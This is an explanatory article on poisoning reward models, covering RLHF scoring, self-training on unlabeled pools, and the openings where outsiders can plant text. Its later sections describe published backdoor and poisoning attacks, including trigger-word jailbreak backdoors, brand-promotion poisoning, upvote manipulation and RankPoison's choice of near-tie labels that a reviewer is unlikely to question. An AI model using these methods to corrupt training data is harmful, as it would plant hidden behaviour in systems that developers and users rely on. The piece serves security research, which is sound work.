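# Poisoning a reward model through its unlabeled training data

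## What is a reward model, and how can training data be turned against it?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores another AI model's outputs by how much people would prefer them. Developers use the scores to train that other model or to pick the best of several of its outputs. Chatbots are the best-known application. Nobody can write down a formula for a helpful or tactful answer, so developers collect judgements from people, fit a reward model to them, and use its scores in place of human judgements during the long training that follows. If the reward model has learned something wrong, that training pushes the chatbot towards the mistake.

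Data poisoning means adding or altering training data so that the trained model misbehaves in a way the attacker wants. Most research on poisoned reward models assumes that the attacker controls some of the human judgements. But reward models, and the language models developers build them from, also learn from a lot of text that nobody has judged, much of it from sources that strangers can add to.

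### From comparisons to scores

The standard way to build and use a reward model is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). As Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes it, the process starts with a language model that can already follow instructions. The model writes two responses to a prompt, and a person, or sometimes a trusted AI model, marks the better one. The prompt and its two responses are called a preference pair, and the mark is called an annotation. Developers ask for comparisons because people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. The annotation records only which response was better, so both may be wrong.

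Next, the developers train the reward model to predict these choices. In the last step, they train a policy, the model whose outputs they want to improve. The policy answers a large set of prompts, the reward model scores the answers without any human judgment, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely.

The usual link between comparisons and scores is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. If the reward model gives response A the score $r_A$ and response B the score $r_B$, the probability that a judge prefers A is the logistic function of the difference:

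$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice the annotator really made:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the score gap is 1 and the model predicts that A wins with probability 0.73. The loss is 0.31 if the annotator chose A and 1.31 if the annotator chose B. The size of the loss gradient with respect to the score gap equals the probability the model gave to the opposite outcome, so it is 0.27 for the label that agrees with the model and 0.73 for the one that contradicts it. A false label therefore changes the score gap more than a true one does, at least until the model has learned to predict the false label.

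Scores of 102 and 101 would have given the same prediction, since only the difference enters the formula. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore treats a reward model as a proxy learned from comparisons rather than an absolute measuring device. This means an auditor looking for poisoned data cannot tell that a score is wrong without comparing it with another score.

Lambert describes the common way to build a reward model, which is to take a language model and add a small layer that turns its final internal state into one number, the score. Most of what the reward model has learned about language therefore comes from the underlying model's training, before any annotations were used.

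### Kinds of poisoning

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) defines poisoning broadly as an attack during the training stage of a machine-learning system. Some attackers only want to make the system useless. In an early attack on spam filters, researchers wrote training examples of spam filled with many words from ordinary mail, and the filter began to block ordinary mail. Routine accuracy checks quickly reveal that kind of damage.

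Targeted poisoning aims to change a model's output on one input or a handful. For example, the attacker might want an image classifier to label one particular photograph of a horse as a bird while still classifying every other photograph correctly. The classifier's average accuracy on a large test set will hardly change.

A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen feature, called the trigger. NIST's example is BadNets, a 2017 attack in which researchers added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels to a class the researchers chose. The trained classifier then put any image with the patch into that class. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) simulated dishonest annotators who put a secret trigger word in their prompts and marked the more harmful response as better. The resulting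 reward models tended to prefer harmful responses when the word was present and kept their normal accuracy when it was absent.

BadNets and the dishonest annotators both relied on false labels, which a second reviewer could catch. In clean-label poisoning, every planted example has the label an honest annotator would give it. Malware detection is a natural example, because anyone can submit a file to a shared threat-intelligence service, where antivirus software then labels it. The attacker chooses the file's contents but doesn't tamper with the labelling. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on cleaning poisoned datasets, calls such attacks stealthier, since they survive an inspection that would expose a flipped label. However, NIST notes that clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned examples.

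Poisoning unlabeled data is a similar but distinct attack, where unlabeled data means prompts, responses or web text that go into training without annotation. Carlini (2021), in *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning*, planted unlabeled images, and the classifier under attack assigned the wrong label itself. A person might have labelled the images correctly or thrown some of them out as strange. The experiment used image classifiers, and whether the attack would work on a reward model is a separate question.

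Researchers measure the size of an attack by its poisoning rate, the share of a dataset that the attacker controls. They measure its effect by its attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the model behaves as the attacker intended. Both numbers are hard to interpret without knowing the dataset and the test. A poisoning rate of one per cent in a dataset of 700,000 preference pairs is 7,000 pairs, which one determined person could perhaps produce. In a web-text corpus of 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), the same rate is 2.6 billion tokens.

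### Where text without annotations gets in

An attacker's most direct way in is through a pool of responses that the reward model labels itself. In *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training*, He, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model on a small annotated set, used it to predict the better response in each pair of a much larger set, and retrained it on its most confident predictions. These predictions are called pseudo-labels, and repeating the process is called self-training. For two of their three models, the pairs came from a mixture of eight open datasets, whose existing labels He and colleagues mostly withheld. A contributor to a public dataset like these could supply both responses in a pair. If the developer's own language model writes the responses, an outsider can at most supply prompts.

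An attacker also gets less leverage from a pseudo-label than from a false annotation, because a pseudo-label matches what the model already predicts. The attacker has to get the model to make a mistake before training on pseudo-labels can reinforce it. He and colleagues kept a pseudo-label only if the model gave it a probability of at least 0.8, so by the arithmetic above, its pull is at most 0.2 when the model first trains on it.

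Prompts give an attacker a narrower opening. Developers may gather them from users' conversations or from the test questions a model is about to answer. Test-time reinforcement learning, the subject of *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), uses test questions. In the majority-vote form of the method, a model answers each unlabeled prompt several times, the most common answer becomes the pseudo-label, and answers that match it earn a reward. The vote replaces a separate reward model.

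An attacker who adds a prompt to that stream does not choose the answers, so the effect depends on how the model already tends to respond. *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) injected prompts meant to draw out harmful answers. Training made a model refuse more if its answers were mostly refusals at the start, and comply more if they were mostly harmful. Planted prompts can also reach ordinary policy training, because developers may reuse the reward model's training prompts. Rando and Tramèr assumed such reuse, but their attacker also labelled responses, and so was stronger than one who can only write prompts.

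Learning from strangers' messages has also gone wrong outside the laboratory. NIST gives the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its exchanges with Twitter users in 2016. Microsoft took it down after less than 24 hours.

The pretraining corpus is the large body of mostly web text from which a base language model first learns. It is the furthest of the three from the reward model and the easiest for an attacker to tamper with. Some dataset publishers distribute lists of web addresses instead of the pages themselves, and NIST points out that an attacker may be able to buy domains on such a list and replace their content.

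Values that a base model learns in pretraining can survive into a reward model built on it. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compared reward models built on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. The two groups differed systematically in the values expressed by their highest- and lowest-scoring words, and the study traced these differences to the base models. The differences persisted in reward models trained for the study with controls for the source and quantity of data. Nobody had planted these values, so the study leaves open whether an attacker could use pretraining to give a reward model a chosen preference. The evidence on deliberate planting comes from language models. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that a backdoor required roughly the same number of poisoned documents whether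 the corpus held 6 billion or 260 billion tokens.

The table compares the three openings. The attacker knowledge it lists as necessary is partly inferred. For response pools, the entry is based on Carlini's attack on image classifiers, in which the attacker knew the type of network, the training algorithm and at least one labeled example. A version of that attack without any knowledge of the training examples also worked, but less reliably.

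| Where unlabeled data enters | Who can write to it | What the attacker must know | Stage it corrupts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response pools that the reward model labels itself | Contributors to the public datasets that fill the pool | How the model assigns pseudo-labels; preferably one annotated example | Reward-model training |
| Prompts from users or test sets | Users of the product; authors of prompt collections and tests | How the model already tends to answer such prompts | Policy training, including training at test time; reward-model training if developers reuse the prompts there |
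| Pretraining corpus | Anyone who can publish or replace a page that the dataset includes | Which sources the dataset draws on; little about the later reward model | The base model, and through it possibly the reward model and the policy |

### Why the data goes unreviewed

The obvious remedy is to have people read the data first, but that is expensive. Lambert puts the 2026 price of one human preference label at around a dollar or more, and sometimes above ten. The eight-dataset mixture that He and colleagues used holds about 700,000 pairs, and their largest model started from annotations on one-sixteenth of it, or 43,750 pairs. At Lambert's prices, annotating everything would cost roughly $700,000 to $7 million, and annotating the sixteenth roughly $44,000 to $440,000. A reviewer checking the model's predicted labels on the remaining 656,250 pairs would have to read both responses and decide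 which was better, which is the same work as annotating them, presumably at the same wage. Carlini makes the same point about images, that human review of the unlabeled data removes the reason for collecting it.

Carlini acknowledges that discarding obviously wrong examples may take much less work than labelling them. Reading a medical scan may require a doctor, for example, but anyone can recognize a picture that isn't a scan. The equivalent for text would be to delete gibberish and stray material without ranking anything, which should remove clumsy poison but miss fluent poison.

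AI annotation lowers the cost more. Lambert puts the price of a label from a leading AI model at under one cent, so a developer could have all 700,000 pairs labeled for less than $7,000. The protection would then be only as good as the annotating model. Lambert describes AI preference labels as low in noise and high in bias, meaning that the same errors tend to recur across the data. It is hard to say how much leading developers rely on AI labels, because the balance of human and AI preference data behind the latest models is not public.

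A pretraining corpus is too large for people to review in full. One person reading 250 words a minute without sleep would need about 1,500 years to read the largest corpus in the experiments of Souly and colleagues, and NIST cites an estimate that training a very large model efficiently takes 11 trillion tokens, about forty times as many as that corpus contains. Developers therefore have to rely on automatic filters, and NIST warns that finding poisoned data in a corpus of this size may be very difficult.

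## How do reward models learn from data nobody has annotated?

The effect a planted text can have on a reward model depends on how the training method uses the text. In self-training, the reward model labels the text and then learns from its own labels. In unsupervised pretraining, it learns to generate the text without any preference labels. Some developers build the label into the example, for instance by pairing a web caption with a damaged copy and treating the original as better. Outsiders can get text into the training data for most of these methods, but they have much more control over the label in some than in others.

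### Self-training on pairs of responses

*SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) applied self-training to reward models for simulated robots. A scripted teacher compared short clips of a robot's behaviour, and the reward model learned to predict the teacher's choices. It then predicted choices for pairs the teacher had not compared, and trained on a prediction only if its probability exceeded 0.99, or 0.999 on some tasks. *SURF* also cropped clips at random, assuming that a slightly shorter clip would keep its rank. On a complex manipulation task with a few hundred comparisons, the robot succeeded about 100% of the time, compared with about 50% without self-training and cropping. Outsiders could not add to the pool of unannotated clips, because it held only the robot's own past behaviour.

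He and colleagues built a version for language models, called Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling (SSRM). Two of their three reward models are language models that answer a multiple-choice question. They read a prompt with two responses marked A and B, and the probability they give to a letter is their confidence that this response is better. Training goes as follows:

1. Train the model on the annotated pairs.
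2. Have it predict the better response in every pair of the unlabeled pool. An outsider's text enters here, as the prompt or as one or both of the responses.
3. Keep the pairs where the predicted probability is at least 0.8, and treat each of these predictions as a certain label.
4. Train a fresh copy of the original language model on the annotated pairs and the kept pairs together.
5. Return to step 2 with the new model. He and colleagues ran three rounds.

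The threshold in step 3 removes doubtful labels. It is also needed because, as He and colleagues point out, training on all the predictions would only reproduce the model that made them.

The model labels the whole pool again in each round, so a planted pair that misses the threshold in the first round can still pass in the second or third. Its chances probably improve, since the model grows more confident. When He and colleagues trained Llama3-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, about 8% of the pool passed the threshold in the first round, 38% in the second and 47% in the third. By the third round, pseudo-labeled pairs made up 88% of the training data.

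He and colleagues measured the results on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the reward model picks the better response, averaged over four categories, so random guessing would score about 50. Gemma-2B, the smaller model in the table, is from Google.

| Model | Share of pairs annotated | Annotated pairs only | After three rounds of self-training | All pairs annotated |
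|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | One-sixteenth | 68.83 | 84.19 | 86.21 |
| Gemma-2B | One-quarter | 52.44 | 62.54 | 65.76 |

Self-training closed 88% of the gap for Llama3-8B and 76% for Gemma-2B. Without self-training, Llama3-8B scored 83.72 when trained on a quarter of the annotations. The unlabeled pool therefore substituted for roughly 131,000 further annotations, which would cost at least $131,000 at Lambert's price of a dollar or more each.

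The experiment was probably easier for the method than real use would be. The "unlabeled" pool was public preference data with the labels hidden, so other people had already selected the prompts and responses as worth comparing, and the pool closely resembled the annotated pairs. Text scraped for the purpose would be messier. The benchmark, RewardBench, also has limits. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found in *Skywork-Reward-V2* that as RewardBench scores rise from about 80 to above 90, scores on newer benchmarks do not consistently rise. The improvement did carry over to a policy, however. He and colleagues had the Gemma reward model label training pairs for a small policy before and after its self-training. The policy scored 1.76 on MT-Bench, a chatbot test marked by GPT-4, with the earlier reward model and 2.29 with the later one.

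The third model, PairRM, is a small ready-made reward model that went through the loop with no new annotations. Its accuracy rose from 39.80 to 88.91 on the safety category but fell from 53.29 to 42.98 on the harder chat comparisons. Unlabeled text and a model's own predictions can therefore greatly change its accuracy on a whole category, for better or worse. He and colleagues acknowledge that a weak starting model could produce bad pseudo-labels and spread its errors through later rounds, but they expect the threshold to prevent much of this. They also found that self-training made Gemma's confidence match its accuracy more closely. They measured this on ordinary data, though, so it doesn't show how the loop would respond to text written to mislead it.

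### One pool, many users

SSRM learns one set of preferences for all users, whereas a personalized reward model has to learn each user's preferences, often from a few dozen comparisons. *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) adds a large pool of data that all users share. Each entry is a prompt and a single response, with no rival response, label or user attached. An outsider could therefore plant an entry by supplying just one response, which the system might then label for many users.

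Labeling a single response is harder than labeling a pair. Since the Bradley–Terry formula depends only on score differences, ordinary training does not make scores comparable across prompts. Xu and colleagues give the example of a model that scores the user's chosen response 101 and the rejected one 100 on one prompt, then 1 and 0 on another. Both rankings are right, but no single cutoff can separate the good responses from the bad ones, because the rejected response with 100 scores far above the chosen one with 1. The chosen response scores higher in three of the four possible pairings of a chosen response with a rejected one.

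Their remedy is score centering. Training on the annotated pairs includes an extra penalty on the average of the two scores:

$$\text{penalty} = \left(\frac{r_{\text{chosen}} + r_{\text{rejected}}}{2}\right)^2$$

The penalty pushes each pair's average score towards zero but doesn't constrain the gap between the two scores. In the example, exact centering would give both pairs scores of 0.5 and −0.5, and all four comparisons would be correct.

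The method then calibrates the scores, turning them into probabilities. For each user, it fits a curve to the scores of the responses that user chose and rejected, and the curve never falls as the score rises. The curve estimates the probability that the user would choose a response with a given score. If the estimate for a pool response is above a confidence threshold, which Xu and colleagues set between 0.6 and 0.9 depending on the benchmark, the response gets the pseudo-label "good" for that user. If the estimate is below one minus the threshold, the response gets "bad". The method skips responses in between. Each user has a separate scoring function and curve, so the same response can be labeled good for one user and bad for another.

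The method fits the curve using only annotated comparisons, so planted responses cannot distort it directly. They could still affect it indirectly, because the method refits the curve to the scores of a model trained on the pool.

At the start of each round, the method resets the trained part of the reward model to random values. Xu and colleagues trained only a thin scoring layer on top of a frozen model, the 8-billion-parameter version of Skywork-Reward-V2. If the frozen model had learned something harmful from its own training data, resetting the layer would not remove it.

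PerSPL's gains over the best competing methods are modest. On Chatbot Arena, a collection of real users' comparisons of chatbot answers, it correctly predicted 83.0% of choices for users it had trained on, against 81.3% for the best competitor. For new users with 12 annotated pairs each, it reached 81.0% against 78.4%. The test without centering is more informative about poisoning. Without centering, training on the pool lowered accuracy for the users in training by 2.9 to 6.5 points, while with it, accuracy rose by 0.5 to 1.8 points. Badly scaled scores were enough to make unlabeled data harmful to a reward model, even though nobody had tampered with the pool.

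It also matters which AI models wrote the responses. In a test with a fifth of the annotations deliberately flipped, the unlabeled pool added 3.21 points to the average when its responses came from the same models as the annotated ones, and 0.66 points when they all came from other models. Because a pool of unfamiliar responses can still raise the average slightly, a developer who watched only the average would see no reason to reject it.

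All the pools in these experiments came from existing benchmarks, with the preference labels removed. They ranged from 3,166 responses for Chatbot Arena to 149,632 for a set of summaries of Reddit posts. The method usually scored 1,000 candidates per user at each update instead of labeling the whole pool. If it drew them at random, a single planted summary had less than a 1% chance of coming up for any one user at a given update.

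### Learning to write the responses first

Pseudo-labels are not the only way to use unlabeled responses. Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *GRAM*, pretrain a reward model on prompts and pairs of responses without any preference between them. The model reads the prompt and learns to write both responses, one after the other. For a prompt $x$ with responses $y_a$ and $y_b$, training maximizes

$$\log P(y_a \mid x) + \log P(y_b \mid x, y_a)$$

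The second term trains the model to predict one response after seeing the other. Wang, Gan and colleagues argue that this teaches the model how two answers to the same prompt can differ before it learns which one people prefer. In a second stage, they train the model on annotated preferences and use label smoothing to discourage overconfidence, giving the preferred response a target probability of 0.9 instead of 1.

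The pretraining used 400,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback, a public preference collection, without their labels. The 8-billion-parameter version scored 85.1 on RewardBench. The same kind of model without this pretraining scored 80.0, or 80.7 with label smoothing, so the unlabeled stage seems to add about four and a half points. A 3-billion-parameter version gained about as much, from 79.0 with smoothing alone to 83.6.

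The subject of the unlabeled text also made a difference. Wang, Gan and colleagues trained several models to judge summaries, each with the same 5,000 annotated pairs. The model without pretraining got 56.5% of comparisons right. Pretraining on 100,000 pairs that contained no summaries raised this to 67.4%, general data with some summaries gave 71.6%, and summaries alone gave 74.7%. An attacker who wanted to change how a reward model judges a particular subject would presumably do best to plant text on that subject.

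GRAM's first stage has no confidence threshold, because it doesn't predict which response is better. The model learns to write the text of any pair that gets into the pool. An outsider can therefore plant text more easily than in SSRM, but has less control over its effect. The preferences come entirely from the annotated second stage, and the GRAM experiments don't show whether planted text could tilt them. The second stage might also be short, since a pretrained GRAM model reached 75.6% accuracy with only 3,000 annotated summary comparisons, close to the 77.8% of a model trained on 92,000. Developers who use such a small set will have fewer honest annotations to correct whatever the model learned in the first stage.

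### Self-training with written reasons

In *GRAM-R²*, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) combine self-training with a reward model that explains its choice before making it. Annotated explanations are even scarcer than annotated preferences, so they trained a separate model to write explanations. They started with 40,500 comparisons from the HelpSteer3 dataset, in which people had explained their judgements. The explaining model receives a prompt, two responses and a label, and learns to justify the label.

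With this model the researchers wrote explanations for a million public preference pairs that had labels but no reasons. They generated four explanations for each pair and kept the most specific one, meaning the one that was likely given the pair and its label but unlikely without them. They then trained the reward model on the result. Three rounds of self-training followed, each with a new batch of 750,000 unlabeled examples. In each round, the reward model predicted a label for each example several times and took the majority answer, a voting step that other methods use as the reward itself. The researchers kept the 500,000 examples with the most confident labels, had the explaining model write a reason for each label, and retrained the reward model on everything collected so far.

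An outsider's text would enter through the new batches, which came from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites written by the public. Among these methods, this is the clearest case of an unlabeled pool that almost anyone could add to. The filter also keeps a larger share of examples than SSRM's does, at two-thirds of each batch. Wang, Mu and colleagues found that keeping 300,000 examples gave the model too little to learn from, while keeping 700,000 let in too many wrong labels.

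If a wrong label gets through, the explaining model will write an argument for it, because its task is to justify whatever label it receives. Rule-based checks reject explanations that are too long, fail to address the predicted label or break the required format, but a fluent defence of the wrong response could pass them all.

The 8-billion-parameter reward model scored 85.7% on RM-Bench, a benchmark that tests sensitivity to subtle differences between responses. A similar model trained on the same million labels without explanations scored 79.2%, and a standard scoring model scored 76.0%. The paper's headline gains of 6.9 and 10.1 points are slightly larger and match a version that votes over 16 answers. Not all of the improvement comes from unlabeled data, since the full method also trains on the human explanations. Self-training on pseudo-labels without reasons scored 80.4%, only 1.2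 points above the 79.2% baseline, but a version that used the 1.5 million unlabeled examples and skipped the million labeled pairs still reached 82.6%.

Wang, Mu and colleagues ran the self-training loop only once, with the 8-billion-parameter model, and then used the resulting 2.5 million examples to train reward models built on other language models. This saves a lot of computing, but a mistake in the pseudo-labels, planted or not, could spread to models that did none of the labeling.

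### Labels built into the data

Some methods need neither annotations nor predictions, because the way developers make each example determines its label. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model for text about images. They took captions from the web, made a perturbed version of each, and trained the model to score the original higher. They trained only a thin layer of a few thousand parameters on top of a frozen vision-language model, and used labeled data only to choose which of the frozen model's layers it should read from. With a 32-billion-parameter base model, the reward model matched or beat OpenAI's GPT-4o on three benchmarks, using about a thousandth of the computation that fine-tuning would take.

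With this method, an outsider who writes a web caption has written the preferred response, without having to get a model to choose it as in self-training. But the caption is compared only with an altered copy of itself, so what an attacker could teach depends on what the alteration changes. If the alteration swaps the objects in a caption, for example, the reward model learns about objects and perhaps little about tone.

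Li and colleagues also trained two versions of the reward model on separate halves of the same data. The two tied on the benchmark but differed by 6.4 points at judging hallucinations, which are statements the image does not support. The choice of examples had changed what the model rewarded without changing its benchmark score. The experiment involved no attacker, but a poisoned subset might go unnoticed in the same way.

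Web text plays a smaller part in POLAR, the system described in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025). Its developers took openings of up to 1,024 tokens from the kind of corpus used to pretrain language models. One language model continues each opening twice, and a different model continues it once. One of the first model's continuations serves as a reference, and the reward model learns to favour that model's other continuation over the different model's. The training set holds 3.6 trillion tokens, written by 184 models and training checkpoints. A web author can supply an opening, and so influence what the models write about, but cannot write the responses or decide which is better. The publisher of an open model in the set would have more influence.

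### Who uses these methods, and who fills the pools

Companies are interested in these methods. Three of SSRM's five authors had Amazon affiliations, and GRAM-R² had contributors from Tencent's WeChat AI group. There is much less evidence that products use the methods, and no major laboratory appears to have published an account of a deployed chatbot whose reward model labeled its own training data.

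The closest thing to such an account is *WorldPM* (2025), in which Alibaba's Qwen team describes training on 15 million preference examples from public forums. The team integrated the resulting model into its internal RLHF pipeline and reports gains of 4% to 8% on in-house tests. The examples came with preferences, which forum users presumably supplied along with the text, so this isn't evidence of self-training.

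Skywork AI's pipeline relies on a model's confidence at a much larger scale. Liu and colleagues gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and models. In the first stage, people checked some of the pairs, and language models labeled others using the human judgements as a guide. This produced about a million pairs and a reward model. The second stage used no human annotation and covered tens of millions of pairs whose original labels did not come from people. A pair stayed in without further checking if the reward model was confident enough in its existing label. The company trained and released eight reward models using 26 million of the pairs, and PerSPL builds on one of them.

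Each of these pairs came with a label from its source, so they were not strictly unlabeled. Someone who planted data in one of those sources could propose the label along with the text. But as in SSRM, the reward model's confidence in its own judgement replaced human review.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) also used 5,000 unlabeled examples to train reward models based on two commercial models, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 4 Sonnet. These reward models outperformed ones trained on 512 human labels, by 15.2% for Haiku and 6% for Sonnet. Against thousands of production-grade human labels, the unsupervised method was slightly ahead for Haiku but behind for Sonnet, so in this test human labels were still the better choice for a developer with a strong model and a budget for annotation. The paper predicts that this will reverse once models are far better than people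 at the tasks they are trained on.

The table lists the source of each method's text. The last column is an inference from the published setups, since none of these experiments included an attacker.

| Method | Source of the unlabeled text | Where the label comes from | What an outsider could write |
|---|---|---|---|
| SURF | The robot's own past behaviour | The model's confident prediction | Nothing |
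| SSRM | Public preference datasets with labels hidden | The model's confident prediction | Prompts and responses, by contributing to a dataset |
| PerSPL | Benchmark responses with labels removed | A confident prediction for each user | Single responses, by contributing to a benchmark's source |
| GRAM, first stage | Public preference pairs with labels ignored | No label | Prompts and responses, by contributing to a dataset |
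| GRAM-R² | Stack Exchange | The model's confident prediction, with a written reason | Posts on the site |
| Caption training | Web captions | The original counts as better than an altered copy | The preferred response |
| POLAR | Model-written continuations of web text | Which model wrote the continuation | The opening of the text |

Most of the research pools are therefore public datasets, but a company might use other data. A company with a popular chatbot has its users' conversations, and *WildReward* (2026) trains reward models on human interactions of that kind. Every user of the product could add text to such a pool.

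A company can also have its own policy write the responses. *MemReward* (2026) takes reward labels for 20% of such responses and spreads them to the rest through a graph that links related examples. The resulting policy performs nearly as well as one trained with labels for every response. Outsiders could at most supply the prompts for this kind of data.

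## How much control over the labels does an attacker need?

Most poisoning experiments have targeted ordinary preference training rather than self-training. Their attackers range from someone who writes responses and picks the winner to someone who can only type prompts. As attackers lose control over the labels, they need a substitute for false labels, such as knowledge of the model's internals or a mistake the reward model already makes.

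### Writing the responses and the labels

In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) let the attacker add complete preference pairs to a public dataset. The attacker wants a chatbot to keep mentioning a chosen target, such as Coca-Cola or refugees, favourably or unfavourably. The researchers had Google's PaLM 2 write replies that mentioned the target but otherwise stayed close to good existing ones. At least half of the planted pairs marked such a reply as better than one that people had rejected. The rest marked a reply with the opposite sentiment as the worse of the two.

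They added 3,500 poisoned pairs to a dataset of 349,000 built from Reddit votes (1%) and 2,000 to a dataset of 44,000 from Anthropic's helpfulness data (4.6%). The poisoned reward models preferred a planted reply to the one people had originally chosen in 90% of the Reddit test pairs and 88% of the Anthropic ones, up from 65% and 22%. Accuracy on ordinary pairs stayed at 72% to 73%. An honest annotator might often have agreed with the planted labels, since a clean reward model preferred the planted reply to the rejected one in 80% of the Reddit pairs.

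To train a policy, the researchers ran three rounds in which they sampled 32 replies to each prompt and fine-tuned the policy on the reply that the reward model scored highest. They counted the attack as a success if the share of prompts whose top reply mentioned the target as intended rose over the rounds and ended at 10% or more. It succeeded in 18 of 24 combinations of dataset, target and sentiment. On the Anthropic data, favourable mentions appeared for at least 95% of prompts, whatever the target. Baumgärtner and colleagues call this over-aggressive, and people would soon notice the attack if a chatbot praised Coca-Cola in nearly every answer.

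This attacker also planted replies in the examples that the policy imitated before reinforcement learning. They made up 5.1% of those examples for the Reddit data and 2.3% for Anthropic's. The attack worked whenever the policy produced the intended mention in more than 5.3% of its samples after this imitation stage. Baumgärtner and colleagues expect that someone who could poison only the reward model would need a target the policy already mentions about that often. Reinforcement learning cannot reward a response that the policy never writes, which also limits several of the weaker attacks below.

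### Choosing between responses that a model wrote

In Rando and Tramèr's trigger-word experiment, the attacker writes the prompts and labels, but a model writes the responses. They used about 42,500 pairs from Anthropic's harmlessness data. The table shows results for a reward model with 7 billion parameters. Accuracy is the share of test pairs in which the less harmful response scored higher.

| Share of preference pairs poisoned | Accuracy without the trigger | Accuracy with the trigger |
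|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% |
| 0.5% (212 pairs) | 74.5% | 42.5% |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% |

Planting 212 pairs, or 0.5% of the data, was enough to corrupt the reward model, but corrupting the policy took about ten times as many (5%, or roughly 2,100 pairs). Part of this gap depends on when a reward model counts as corrupted. At 0.5%, the model preferred the harmful response in 57.5% of triggered pairs, only slightly above the 50% expected by chance. At 5%, it did so in 71.8%. More planted pairs also put more triggered prompts into the policy's training, which gives the policy more chances to write a harmful response and be rewarded for it.

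A poisoning rate of 3% was enough if the policy trained for two passes over the data, or if every planted prompt was about murder. The murder backdoor carried over poorly to other harmful topics, however. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) later tested a reward model that Rando and Tramèr had released, which was trained with 10% of its pairs poisoned. Adding the trigger reversed the model's preference in 92.5% of the cases it ranked correctly without the trigger.

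Some developers use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, making the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one. *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* (2024) found that poisoning 0.5% of the data could plant a backdoor through DPO, compared with the 3–4% it attributes to earlier work on reinforcement learning. Its attacker had full access to the model when choosing which examples to poison.

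However, DPO does not always make poisoning easy. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) poisoned 10% of the pairs to make models criticise AI unasked whenever the subject came up. The attack succeeded on 30% of test prompts with Pythia and 7% with Qwen. The paper concludes that the models' learned preference for the poisoned responses carried over only partly to what they wrote.

If a developer trains on users' votes, ordinary users have almost the same powers as a dishonest annotator. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) simulated a user who prompts a chatbot so that it states a falsehood about half the time, then upvotes the falsehood whenever it appears. An even split helps the attacker because upvotes can't reinforce a falsehood the model never states, and they change little if the model already states it every time.

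Hillel and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model directly on 2,000 rated responses, 200 of them planted. Given a true and a false statement about an invented animal, the model chose the false one 51% to 65% of the time, depending on the prompts used, up from 5% before the attack. When the attacker could also write the responses, this rose to 97%. The model rarely repeated the falsehood in open-ended answers, doing so in only 16% of them even when half of 10,000 training examples were planted. Insecure code was easier to plant, and appeared in 60% of open-ended coding answers with only 200 planted examples. They suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it can already do than to teach it a new fact.

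### Flipping labels on existing pairs

An attacker who can only flip labels has to work with prompts and responses that other people chose. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) notes that this attacker cannot set rewards freely or create new comparisons, and that it is hard to predict how flipping a preference will affect the policy.

It therefore matters which labels the attacker flips. In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) set out to make a chatbot's answers longer, and so more expensive, since companies commonly charge by the token. Their method, RankPoison, uses a clean reward model to select labels in three steps:

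1. Keep only the pairs in which the preferred response is the shorter one.
2. Among these, keep the pairs whose two responses get the closest scores from the clean reward model.
3. Flip the labels on the pairs with the largest difference in length, up to 5% of the dataset.

The second step limits the damage to the reward model's judgement of harm. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, flipping a label changes the loss by exactly the score gap:

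$$\left|\log \sigma(d) - \log \sigma(-d)\right| = |d|, \qquad d = r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}$$

If the clean model gives two responses scores of 2 and 1, its loss is 0.31 with the correct label and 1.31 with the false one. The difference equals the gap between the scores, so a false label on a near-tie raises the model's loss only slightly. A second reviewer would presumably also be least likely to question such a label.

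The dataset held about 330,000 pairs, so 5% was around 16,500 labels. The poisoned policy gave longer answers than a clean one on 73.1% of prompts, against 57.1% when the researchers flipped randomly chosen labels from step 1. The average answer grew from 63 to 86 tokens. The share of harmful answers rose from 7.4% to 9.9%, compared with 13.7% for random flips. The reward model appeared to change much less, going from a preference for short answers to almost no length preference. It preferred the longer response in 50.2% of test pairs, up from 41.5%. In a backdoor version, the attacker flipped labels only on questions containing "How". Answers were longer on 70.2% of questions beginning with that word and on 54.4% of other prompts.

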